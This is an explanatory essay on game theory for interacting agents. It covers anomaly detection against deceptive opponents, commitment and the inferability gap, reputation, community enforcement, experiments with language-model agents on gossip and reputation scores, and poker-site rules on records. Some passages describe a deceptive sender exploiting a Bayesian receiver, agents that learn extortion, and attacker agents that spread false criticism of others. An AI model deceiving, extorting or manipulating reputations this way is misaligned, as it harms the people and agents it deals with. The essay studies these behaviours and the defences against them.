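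An agent can still notice that something is wrong. Suppose two players repeatedly split $100. A sender proposes a split, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing that round. The receiver knows of two types of sender. One makes random offers between $0 and $100, and the other raises its offer after every refusal.

A deceptive sender offers less than $20 every time and ignores refusals. This rules out the second type, so a receiver using Bayes' rule concludes that the sender is random. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever it gets. But a random sender would make ten offers in a row below $20 only about once in ten million times. The receiver can therefore tell that neither type on its list explains the offers well, even though it doesn't know what the sender is doing.

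Alon and colleagues give the agent a test for such anomalies and a defensive policy that ignores its beliefs about the opponent. In the example, the receiver could refuse every further offer, which would cost the sender more than it costs the receiver. A sender who expects this has to make offers that still look random, and those average about $50. The threat therefore limits how much the sender can take, even if the receiver never carries it out.

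In tests on a repeated game of this kind and a zero-sum game where only one player knew which of two payoff tables applied, the method reduced exploitation by deeper reasoners and led to more equal outcomes. An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), acknowledges that a deeper reasoner can take the defence into account and manipulate it, although with less freedom to exploit the agent than before. False alarms are another risk. An honest partner that has just switched to a new model might behave in ways that fit none of the agent's expectations, and refusing to deal with it would hurt both sides.

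### Committing to a strategy that others can read

When interests partly coincide, an agent may gain by letting others know its strategy. Economists call this Stackelberg commitment. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower who knows it plays the best response. If the strategy is random, the follower knows the probability of each action but not which one the leader will take next.

In the car example, suppose the car's software makes it stop 51% of the time and the pedestrian knows this. Waiting gives the pedestrian 1.02 on average and crossing gives 1, so the pedestrian waits. The car then proceeds 49% of the time and averages 0.98. Without commitment, the car averages 0 in equilibrium.

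A leader can get the benefit of committing first without announcing its strategy if its opponent is a learner, because the learner works out the best response for itself. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can earn nearly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating a fixed strategy, as long as none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by an alternative. This can fail with several learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two in which the leader earns less.

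### The inferability gap

A follower needs time to learn the leader's strategy from its record, and until it does, the leader's payoff may be lower. Karabag and colleagues call this loss the inferability gap. It is the leader's expected payoff when the follower knows the strategy, minus its expected payoff when the follower has to estimate the strategy from past actions.

Suppose the pedestrian has met the 51% car only once. If the car stopped, the pedestrian expects it to stop again and waits. If it didn't, the pedestrian crosses. The car averages −1.42 in the next encounter, so its inferability gap is 0.98 − (−1.42), or 2.40. The table shows the car's expected payoff for different strategies if the pedestrian always responds to the share of past encounters in which the car stopped:

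| Chance that the car stops | Pedestrian knows it | After 1 encounter | After 11 | After 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.98 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −1.08 |
| 60% | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.19 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy depends on how long the record is. After one encounter, the car does best by stopping 90% of the time. This falls to 75% after 11 encounters and 60% after 101. A car that stops 51% of the time is still losing money after 101 encounters because the pedestrian can't yet reliably tell whether it stops more than half the time.

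Karabag and colleagues prove several upper limits on the gap. For a follower who always plays the best response to its estimate, the gap after n earlier encounters is at most

ν ÷ (d × √n)

on a scale where the leader's best and worst payoffs differ by 1. Here ν measures how random the strategy is, and d is its distance from the nearest strategy at which the follower would change its response. If the leader takes action i with probability xᵢ, then ν is the square root of the sum of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over all actions. The limit halves when the number of encounters quadruples. For a strategy with no randomness it is zero after a single encounter.

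The limit can be far above the actual gap. For the car that stops 75% of the time, the limit is about 1.7 after 101 encounters, while the actual gap is almost zero. Karabag and colleagues also derive a limit that shrinks exponentially, which is tighter for strategies like this one. But they show that slow learning is unavoidable for strategies close to the point where the follower changes its response. In one game with a best possible payoff of 0.5, any strategy within 0.01 of that payoff has a gap of at least 0.01 for about the first 250 encounters.

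In a zero-sum game, a leader who plays its equilibrium strategy has no such gap, because the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. The gap is also small when interests are almost identical, since the leader can take the action that suits both. It matters most when interests partly coincide. Karabag and colleagues simulated 10,000 random games of this kind. Strategies chosen to be easy to infer earned more on average over about the first 45 encounters, after which strategies designed for a fully informed follower earned more.

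### A driving experiment with people

Karabag and colleagues also tested the idea with 24 people in a driving simulator. Each participant approached a junction with an autonomous car coming from the side and had to decide whether to stop for it. The payoffs were the same as in the pedestrian example. Participants met two cars 15 times each. Each car had a fixed chance of stopping, between 10% and 90%, which participants estimated before every encounter.

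The participants' estimates moved towards the true values, moving fastest for the cars that almost always or almost never stopped. Most people started with a guess of 50% and moved away from it more slowly than the record justified.

The car that stopped 60% of the time would have earned the most if participants had known its strategy. In practice it lost money on average and did worse than the 75% and 90% cars. A car that always stopped would have done better, earning 0. The cars that stopped less than half the time did better than they would have against fully informed participants, partly because participants tended to stop anyway.

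Each type of car had only about eight participants, so the exact averages are uncertain. The followers were also people, and a program that counts correctly wouldn't be held back by an initial guess of 50%. Its estimates would still have the sampling error shown in the table. An agent that expects only a few dealings with each partner would therefore often do better with a simple, consistent rule than with the theoretically best strategy.

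### Building a reputation

If later partners can read the record of earlier dealings, an agent can establish a commitment once and benefit from it many times. In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees everything that happened before. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player is committed to a particular action. Fudenberg and Levine proved that, in any equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player earns at least nearly as much as it would by openly committing to that action.

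Suppose an agent sells the same product to one buyer after another. A buyer demands a discount if it thinks the chance of getting one is at least half, and otherwise pays the full price. At first, buyers think there is a 1% chance that the agent's instructions forbid discounts. The agent refuses every demand. A buyer who demands a discount thinks the chance of a refusal is at most half, so by Bayes' rule each refusal at least doubles the probability that buyers assign to such instructions. After six refusals that probability is at least 64%, and every later buyer pays the full price. The agent may have no such instructions and only be imitating an agent that has them.

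The agent has to value later sales enough to accept up to six failed ones. The result also depends on buyers treating the whole record as evidence about the same seller. If the owner can change the agent's instructions overnight, buyers have less reason to expect it to keep refusing. Patient buyers who expect to return may also hold out longer.

### When both sides adapt to each other

In these examples, one side commits and the other adapts. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do both. The agents played 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

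The agents were small neural networks that read the full history of the match. They played half of their training matches against another learning agent and half against a simple program that cooperated with fixed probabilities depending on the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

To find out what the agents learned, Weis and colleagues split the training into steps. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to recognise an opponent's strategy during a match and switch to the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means pushing the other side to cooperate while cooperating less itself.

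Suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates only 70% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1), or 0.4 a round. One that always defects earns 0, and one that alternates earns 0.2. A partner that can find its best response will therefore cooperate every time, and the extorter exploits that ability to earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.3 a round.

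In the last step, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthened the effect until both mostly cooperated. Agents in the full mixed training also ended up cooperating with each other. Partway through, they still mostly defected once they recognised an opponent as a simple program that didn't reward cooperation.

The agents cooperated only when they had to infer who their opponent was. When the researchers gave them the simple programs' exact probabilities and told them which opponents were learning agents, the agents ended in mutual defection, which left both sides worse off. The same happened when they trained only against another learning agent. According to Weis and colleagues, agents in both cases had no need to learn to adapt during a match, so their opponents had no adaptation to exploit through extortion.

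The outcome was less stable with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, than with the researchers' own method. Pairs of extorters trained with A2C at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back into mutual defection. In the earlier step, A2C also produced a harsher exploiter, which earned about 1.25 a round against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the exploiter trained with the researchers' method. The experiments covered only the prisoner's dilemma and very small networks. Language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation, so other agents could put them under similar pressure, but these experiments did not test whether that would lead them to cooperate.

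## Cooperation and defection when partners can see past conduct

In the 100-round matches that Weis and colleagues ran, an agent that defected met the same partner again in the next round. Strangers may never meet again, leaving the victim of a defection unable to retaliate. Cooperation can still last if later partners see part of an agent's record and treat it accordingly. Economists call this community enforcement, and biologists call it indirect reciprocity because individuals help those who have helped others.

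The theory uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for the agent choosing the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

An agent gains g by defecting on a cooperator and l by defecting on a defector, and both are positive. The theory also assumes that g is less than l + 1, so that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. The earlier version of the game, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, fits this form with g = 1 and l = 0.5 if one subtracts 1 from each payoff and divides by 2, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged.

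In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study a huge population whose members meet at random to play this game once. Before each encounter, an agent sees k randomly chosen actions that its partner took against others, but not what those others did. A small share of agents are committed, meaning they follow a fixed habit, such as cooperating at random half the time, even when this lowers their payoff. The other agents do whatever gives them the highest payoff in the long run, and they base each choice only on what they have seen of the partner.

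Universal defection is always an equilibrium in this model because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with partners who will defect anyway. Whether cooperation can also last depends on whether g or l is larger.

### When defecting on cooperators pays more

If g is larger than l, universal defection is the only equilibrium, however many past actions agents see. Observers see only an agent's own actions, so a defection does the same damage to its record whoever the partner was. An agent that defects some of the time will therefore defect when it gains the most from doing so.

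In the game with g = 1 and l = 0.5, suppose partners with clean records cooperate 90% of the time and partners with bad records 50%. Defecting gains an average of 0.95 against a clean record and 0.75 against a bad one. Agents then reserve defection for partners with clean records, so no agent has a reason to keep a clean record. An agent that always defects gets the gain every time, and its partners cooperate with it at least as often as with anyone else.

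Earlier theories included ways to sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. In one, each agent cooperates until somebody defects on it, and then defects forever. In a large population, a single agent that always defects is enough to make cooperation break down, because everyone comes to expect that the breakdown has already begun.

In Satoru Takahashi's 2010 solution, as Heller and Mohlin describe it, agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever they have seen. They lose nothing by treating partners with good records better, and this can support any level of cooperation. But once a few agents are committed, a partner's record helps predict what the partner will do now. The gain from defecting then varies with the record, so agents can't be indifferent in every case unless g equals l, which makes the gain the same against everyone.

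A few committed agents can therefore destroy cooperation among strangers, although the mere possibility of commitment helps a single long-lived seller build a reputation.

The result is weaker if agents can also consider their own past and the date. In that case, Heller and Mohlin rule out only full cooperation and suspect that partial cooperation could persist.

### When defecting on defectors pays more

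If l is larger than g and agents see at least two past actions, full cooperation can last. In the original model, essentially only one pattern of behaviour sustains it. Agents cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

Heller and Mohlin work through an example with g = 1, l = 3 and two observed actions. Suppose 1% of agents are committed and choose at random, and one sixth of the others defect after seeing a single defection. About 1.5% of partners then show exactly one defection in their two observed actions, and a third of those partners are committed. Since committed agents defect half the time, a partner with one visible defection will defect with probability 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%.

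Defecting also reduces the agent's expected later payoffs. On average, two future partners see any given action, and one sixth of them respond to a defection by defecting. Each time that happens, the agent gets −3 instead of 1, a loss of 4. The expected loss is 2 × 1/6 × 4, or 1.33, whoever the agent defects on now.

| Defections seen | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting now | Later cost | Best choice |
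|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 17% | 1.33 | 1.33 | Either |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.33 | Defect |

Defecting gains an agent g if its partner cooperates and avoids a loss of l if its partner defects. Because l is larger than g, defecting is more attractive against a partner with a worse record, who is more likely to defect. Agents therefore punish bad records out of self-interest, which gives each agent a reason to keep its own record clean.

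If nobody reacted to a single defection, an agent could defect in 1% of its encounters with almost no consequences, because a partner would see two defections only about once in 10,000 encounters. But if everyone reacted to a single defection, each defection would cause about two more, those would cause four, and cooperation would collapse. If one sixth of agents react, each defection causes about a third of another on average, so the effects of a mistake die out.

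The share of agents that punish single defections tends to correct itself. When it is too low, these agents earn more than the others and their strategy spreads, but they earn less when it is too high.

Seeing only one past action makes cooperation harder, because a partner that always defects looks the same as one that has defected once. Some agents forgive a single defection, so a constant defector can exploit them. Cooperation then also requires g to be less than 1. With two observed actions, everyone recognises the constant defector and it earns nothing.

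Cooperation in this kind of game also survives when agents can use any strategy, see their partner's most recent actions and value future payoffs less than present ones. It survives if they value each round at more than l/(l + 1) of the one before, or 75% when l is 3.

Experiments with people fit the theory loosely. Heller and Mohlin report that people who see three to six past actions typically cooperate 50% to 75% of the time in games where g equals l. In an experiment by Gong and Yang, where g was 0.8 and l was 0.4, people cooperated only 30% to 50% of the time, even though they saw ten past actions and some information about the earlier partners. Heller and Mohlin knew of no other experiment in which g and l differed, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

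### Whom the partner defected against

A defection means something different if the other player was also defecting. Heller and Mohlin therefore compare records that contain different facts about each past encounter. The table shows whether full cooperation can last in four games when agents see at least two encounters:

| Game | Partner's actions | Only whether both cooperated | Both players' actions | Partner's actions, but only against cooperators |
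|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, l = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g = 2.5, l = 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| g = 0.6, l = 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g = 1, l = 0.5 | No | No | No | Yes |

Some records show only that someone defected in an encounter, not who, as when each side in a dispute blames the other. Such records make it safer to defect against a defector, because the encounter will count as a conflict anyway. This is why they can help sustain cooperation in the game with g = 0.6 and l = 0.5. But a player who cooperates with a defector also ends up with a conflict on their record.

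In a game with g = 1 and l = 0.5, defecting on a cooperator raises an agent's payoff by 1, and each later defection by a partner lowers it by 1.5. Deterrence therefore requires each defection to cause at least two thirds of a later defection on average. If the encounter damages both players' records, each defection causes at least four thirds of a later one in total, and defection spreads through the population. In general, cooperation can survive this kind of record only if g is less than (l + 1)/2.

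Showing both players' actions has the same limit. In the game with g = 1 and l = 0.5, punishment would have to be so common that at least about two thirds of the agents seen defecting on a cooperator were ordinary agents reacting to their partner's record. Ordinary agents usually cooperate with a partner whose record is clean, so such a defection would be a fairly mild warning. A mutual defection would be a worse sign, because it usually involves a committed agent. Others would then treat an agent more harshly for defecting on a defector than for defecting on a cooperator, which would remove the incentives that sustain cooperation.

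More information can therefore prevent cooperation. With g = 2.5 and l = 3, cooperation can last if agents see only their partner's past actions, but not if they also see what the partner's opponents did in those games.

The record most favourable to cooperation shows what the partner did when the other player cooperated, and hides what it did when the other player defected. An agent can then punish a defector without damaging its own record. Defecting on a cooperator damages only the defector's record, so in the game with g = 1 and l = 0.5, one such defection can lead to two thirds of a later defection on average without setting off an ever-growing series of defections. This kind of record can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma of the form above.

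### One mark against a defector

A record can also support cooperation if it contains only a single mark. In the model in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), each agent has two encounters, first as a newcomer with an experienced agent and then as an experienced agent with a newcomer. A newcomer who defects on a cooperator gets a mark, which only its next partner sees. The paper cites related work by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in which the rule for updating records and the amount of information they keep determine what cooperation can last.

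Honest agents cooperate with unmarked partners and defect on marked ones. The other agents, who are strategic, always defect in their last encounter because nobody will see the result. As newcomers, they may cooperate to avoid the mark. Each has a private loss between 0 and 1 when a partner defects on them, and those with smaller losses are more willing to cooperate.

Suppose defecting on a cooperator pays 3 and mutual cooperation pays 1. If between 50% and 67% of agents are honest, two stable outcomes are possible: either all strategic newcomers cooperate or all of them defect. Which one occurs depends on what they expect of each other, because a clean record is valuable only if the next newcomer rewards it. The table shows how many strategic newcomers agents must expect to cooperate before cooperation takes over:

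| Honest agents | Strategic newcomers who must be expected to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 65% | 6% |

The overall share of newcomers who cooperate at the tipping point also falls, from 65% when 55% of agents are honest to 57% when 60% are. The tipping point is unstable, so a lower one makes full cooperation easier to reach.

The mark works only if agents weigh probabilities and expect it to last. A strategic newcomer always defects if it judges each action by its worst possible result, or if it knows that all marks will disappear before its next encounter.

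### Language-model agents and gossip

The main experiments with language-model agents test whether agents treat partners with good records better, and whether agents behave better when others will hear about it. They don't test Heller and Mohlin's central prediction, because none uses a game where l is larger than g.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. The two then switch roles and meet new partners, and no pair meets twice. If both players in a pair chose at the same time whether to help each other, this would be a prisoner's dilemma in which g equals l.

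Without public information, a donor gains nothing by helping. Suppose everyone learns of any refusal and then stops helping. A donor who helps gives up c now and receives b in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if γb is at least c, where γ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If b is three times c, γ must be at least one third. The researchers set γ to 0.99.

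Cooperation based on reputation fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody needs a good reputation after that round, so donors refuse to help in it. Since a good reputation won't get them help in the last round, they have no reason to help in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In the gossip condition, each recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Future partners therefore saw other agents' reports of a donor's behaviour and not a log of it. The table shows how often donors helped when the instructions described the game as endless:

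| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased helping for every model. The exact rates for the last three are uncertain because each condition had only five runs, and results varied a lot from run to run. In a prisoner's dilemma version, also with g equal to l, DeepSeek's reasoning model again cooperated every time with gossip, but Gemini cooperated only 23% of the time.

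When the instructions gave a fixed number of rounds, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help, as the theory predicts. Some of the other models kept helping anyway. GPT-4o Mini also helped in more than a third of cases when nobody would hear about it. A high rate of cooperation can therefore mean either that a model has understood the incentives or that it tends to help regardless of them.

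The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompts, which told them to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and to maximise their payoff over the rest of the game. With gossip, the prompts also told donors that the recipient would post a permanent message that all future agents could see and might act on. Without these hints, an agent might not have noticed that its reputation mattered. The prompts also described the game as endless, but the scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

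Gossip also remained fairly effective against bad actors. When one agent always defected and posted nothing, the others helped it less the more they encountered it. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and posted false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked messages against their own experience.

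Replacing the written messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive, several models cooperated less than with written messages. A bare rating may therefore be a poor substitute for an account of what happened, at least for these models.

### Reputation scores and being observed

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Instead of messages, each model saw a stranger's public score, which ranged from −5 to +5 and rose by a point for each recent cooperation and fell by a point for each defection. In half of the prompts, the researchers told the model that its own choice would be public and change its score. In the other half, they told it that the choice was anonymous.

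| Measure | Three reasoning models | Two instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring strangers (+3 to +5) over low-scoring ones (−5 to −3) | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |

Both groups responded much more to the stranger's reputation than to the effect on their own reputation. The instruction-tuned models, which don't write out a chain of reasoning before answering, responded less to both than the reasoning models did. With so few models, however, this difference could be due more to the individual models than to reasoning in general.

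Jung and colleagues also report that when the prompt gave no reputation, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the other models. But the test set contained only ten such trials, so this comparison means little.

Defecting always earns more in a single anonymous round, and it gains the most against a partner who is likely to cooperate, because this game has g = 1 and l = 0.5. Yet the models mostly rewarded good scores, which purely self-interested players would not do. The exception was that, in anonymous rounds, the reasoning models sometimes defected more on strangers with a perfect score of +5 than on those with +4, which is consistent with self-interest.

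Every trial ended after one round, so the future partners existed only in the prompt. The 12-point effect therefore measures how models react to being told that others will see their choice. It doesn't show whether they would learn from experience to protect a reputation.

Among opponents it met repeatedly, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous ones than with exploitative ones. A short reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score raised the difference to 80 points. The same reminder had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not test it in the reputation trials, so it might not make models more careful about their records.

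### How models judge a refusal to help

If agents write reviews or assign scores, cooperation also depends on how they judge each other. The hardest case is an agent that refuses to help another agent with a bad reputation, because an observer can treat the refusal as selfishness or as deserved punishment.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their 43,200 prompts described one person helping or refusing to help someone with a good or bad reputation. The model then had to judge the first person as good or bad.

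Almost all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about people with bad reputations. The researchers compared their answers with four standard norms and simulated a population of 100 people who adopted each norm. Helping gave a benefit five times its cost, people made occasional mistakes, and more successful strategies spread by imitation. The last column shows how often people helped when everyone agreed on each person's reputation:

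| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer or larger ones were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Small deviations could greatly affect cooperation. GPT-4o, for example, was near simple standing but produced little cooperation in the simulation because it sometimes approved of refusing to help good people.

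The ranking changes if people keep their own private opinions. Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob. Under stern judging, someone who thinks Bob is bad will approve, while someone who thinks he is good will not. They now disagree about Alice as well, and the disagreement spreads to anyone who deals with her. In the simulation with private opinions, the norm of Llama 3.3 70B led to almost no cooperation. Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores Bob's reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements were close to image scoring, and its norm still supported a moderate level of cooperation.

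Nearly all of the models' judgements also varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names, and varied more with the situation. They were less consistent for prompts in which someone simply "needs help" than for prompts that specified what the help was for.

Pires and colleagues tested extra instructions on a few of the models. Telling them to aim to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, which in the simulation does worse than simple standing when reputations are public. Asking them to imagine themselves as the potential helper made Phi-4 more forgiving of refusals and Llama 3.1 8B harsher towards anyone who dealt with a bad person. The simulation assumed that everyone adopts the model's verdict, and the researchers didn't test whether the models would act on the norms they applied to others.

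Judging agents by their past conduct is harder in groups, because an agent can't help the good members without also helping the bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies three players who can each put 1 into a shared pool, which is then multiplied and divided equally among them. If the pool doubles, a contribution of 1 returns 0.67 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.33.

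The study found that the most robust norms in this three-player game share one rule. Players should contribute if both others have good reputations, but a player in good standing should hold back if exactly one of them is bad. This immediately stops a new free rider from profiting. The norms can differ on what to do when both others are bad, because that rarely happens once cooperation is established. Some of the stricter norms make it so hard to recover from a bad reputation that a population that starts with too few good players can end up with almost everyone in bad standing.

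The researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' actions, running each case 50 times. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. Given only the rules and the reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whoever the other players were.

Two longer prompts made them more willing to accept punishment. One summarised the norms that work between pairs, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, and that defecting can be acceptable. Pires and colleagues' instruction to maximise cooperation made the models they tested less willing to accept punishment, perhaps because it didn't mention free riders. Even with the longer prompts, GPT-5 and Gemini approved of holding back mainly when both other players were bad, and did so in a minority of runs when only one was. In Wei and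 colleagues' model, a population that relied on such judgements could be invaded by players who never contribute.

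## Rules on who may see, keep or erase a record

Whether strangers can cooperate depends on what their records contain and who sees them, and usually a platform or a lawmaker decides both. Online poker sites had to make these decisions years before AI agents existed, because their players used software to study each other. The main options are:

| Rule | Who gains | What it encourages | How people get around it |
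|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all records | Skilled readers, and agents with a good name | Seeking out weak opponents, protecting a reputation | Taking a new name |
| Agents see only their own encounters | Agents that keep good logs | Logging everything | Pooling logs with others |
| Anonymity | Players with exploitable habits, and cheats | Treating each deal as the last | Recognising agents by their behaviour |
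| Records expire | Agents with old failures | Waiting for a bad mark to disappear | Keeping private copies |
| Agents choose what to show | Agents with something to hide | Collecting good ratings and removing bad ones | Checking other sources |

### Open and private records in poker

Poker software can save a hand history, a list of what happened in each hand. Tracking programs load these histories into a database, and a heads-up display shows an opponent's statistics during play. Players can collect histories from their own games or by watching tables without playing, which is called datamining.

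Card Player's *Online Poker Giant Takes a Stand Against Ranking Sites* describes outside websites where users could look up other players' winnings and return on investment. Third-party datamining services, which Card Player covered separately, also gave players access to opponents' hand histories.

Poker players used open hand histories to find weaker players and join their tables, according to GGB News' *Microgaming Poker Network to Change Hand History Tracking*. A weak player could therefore face opponents who were stronger as well as better informed.

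PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) allowed tracking programs to use only hands the player had taken part in, plus up to 30 observed hands per session to get started. The site prohibited datamining and any tool that relied on a central database of players or hands. Its head of game security told *Card Player* that shared databases could give their users an unfair advantage.

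Heads-up displays could show only raw counts, not figures adjusted for how players in general behave. This ruled out the kind of pooling that helped Shapira and colleagues' predictor forecast the behaviour of agents it had little data on.

When players can see only their own past encounters, two opponents know roughly as much about each other, but AI agents could change this. Suppose a company runs 1,000 shopping agents, and each has dealt with the same seller twice. The company can combine its records of 2,000 encounters with that seller, while a seller who doesn't know the agents belong together has 1,000 separate records of two encounters each. A ban on shared databases would have to cover sharing within a company as well as between companies.

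Enforcing such rules can require a site to watch its users. PokerStars planned to warn players who visited banned ranking sites while its software was open. One professional complained to Card Player that this protected some people's privacy by invading other people's. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16 use of third party software* requires operators to tell players which software they allow, and to deter and detect the use of prohibited software.

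Other sites restricted the data itself. Card Player's *Microgaming Poker Network Acts Against Datamining* reports that Microgaming stopped players from downloading hands in bulk from tables they had only observed. In 2015, partypoker ended all hand downloads. SBC News' *partypoker champions recreational poker with new developments* (2015) reports that players could view the last 12 months of their own hands, but only inside the site's software. A program that reads the screen could still rebuild much of the record.

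### Anonymity

Poker sites also tried hiding names. On partypoker, players joining a cash game saw their opponents' names only after receiving their first hand, so they could no longer pick a table for its weak players, according to SBC News' *partypoker rolls out ecology changes* (2015). Ladbrokes let players choose between ordinary and anonymous tables, according to Card Player's *Ladbrokes Poker Introduces Anonymous Poker Tables*. Ignition promises on its marketing page *Incognito Poker* that opponents will have no playing history to study.

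Opponents at an anonymous table can learn from how a player behaves during a session, but they can't combine this with what they saw in earlier sessions. In a game like poker, this protects players with bad habits and disadvantages those who would have exploited them.

In a market, anonymity also protects cheats, because an agent that takes payment and delivers nothing can move on to a customer who doesn't know about it. Deb and Gonzalez-Diaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, show that agents who observe only their own transactions can still sustain cooperation, after an initial phase in which one group builds trust by passing up chances to cheat. In Deb (2008), players can give names that nobody can verify, and they sustain cooperation by holding a cheat's whole community responsible.

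These solutions may not work in large markets. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) cites experiments in which randomly matched people found it hard to sustain cooperation even in groups of six to ten, although they had some success in groups of four.

Even without a name, an agent's clicks, pauses and writing style can still reveal its model.

### When a new name costs nothing

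Many online markets let participants drop their record by registering again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this reduces cooperation. In their model, randomly matched players play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Weis and colleagues' experiments (1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 if only one defects). In each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

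If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who has just defected unjustifiably, and almost everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, one can defect, gain 1, and return in the next round as a newcomer. To prevent this, established players have to treat newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect on them with probability q.

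Suppose α is 10%. A player who defects and changes its name has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round. It then meets an established player 90% of the time and loses 2 if that player defects on it. The other 10% of the time it meets another newcomer, and loses the chance to gain an extra 1 by defecting as an established player would. The expected cost of changing names is

0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × q = 1.71q

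This has to be at least 1 to cancel the gain from defecting, so q must be at least 58%. Honest newcomers get the same treatment because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. If 20% of players leave each round, it falls to 0.89.

In a large population, distrusting newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved is little fairer than always distrusting them, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when participants occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population does noticeably better than routinely penalizing newcomers.

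Real markets had similar customs. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send theirs first.

A registration fee could replace this bad treatment, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poorer honest users. Friedman and Resnick instead propose an intermediary that certifies only one special name per person in each marketplace. The intermediary checks who is asking but uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the name without seeing it. Others can then trust that the person has no other special name there, and even the intermediary doesn't know whose name it is. People can still use ordinary names, but others have reason to distrust those who do.

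### Letting records expire

If an agent can't escape its record by changing names, someone has to decide how long a bad mark lasts. Most countries with credit bureaus set a limit for borrowers. In the United States, a bankruptcy stays on a person's credit record for seven or ten years, depending on its type. According to research cited by Bhaskar and Thomas, once the mark disappears, credit scores jump and people can borrow more, so lenders seem to lose the information.

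Bhaskar and Thomas found that the precision of a temporary record matters as much as its length. Suppose lenders are supposed to refuse anyone who has defaulted in the last four periods, and the record shows exactly when each default happened. A borrower whose default is about to drop off the record has as much to lose from a new default as someone with a clean record. She would repay, so a lender profits by lending to her now.

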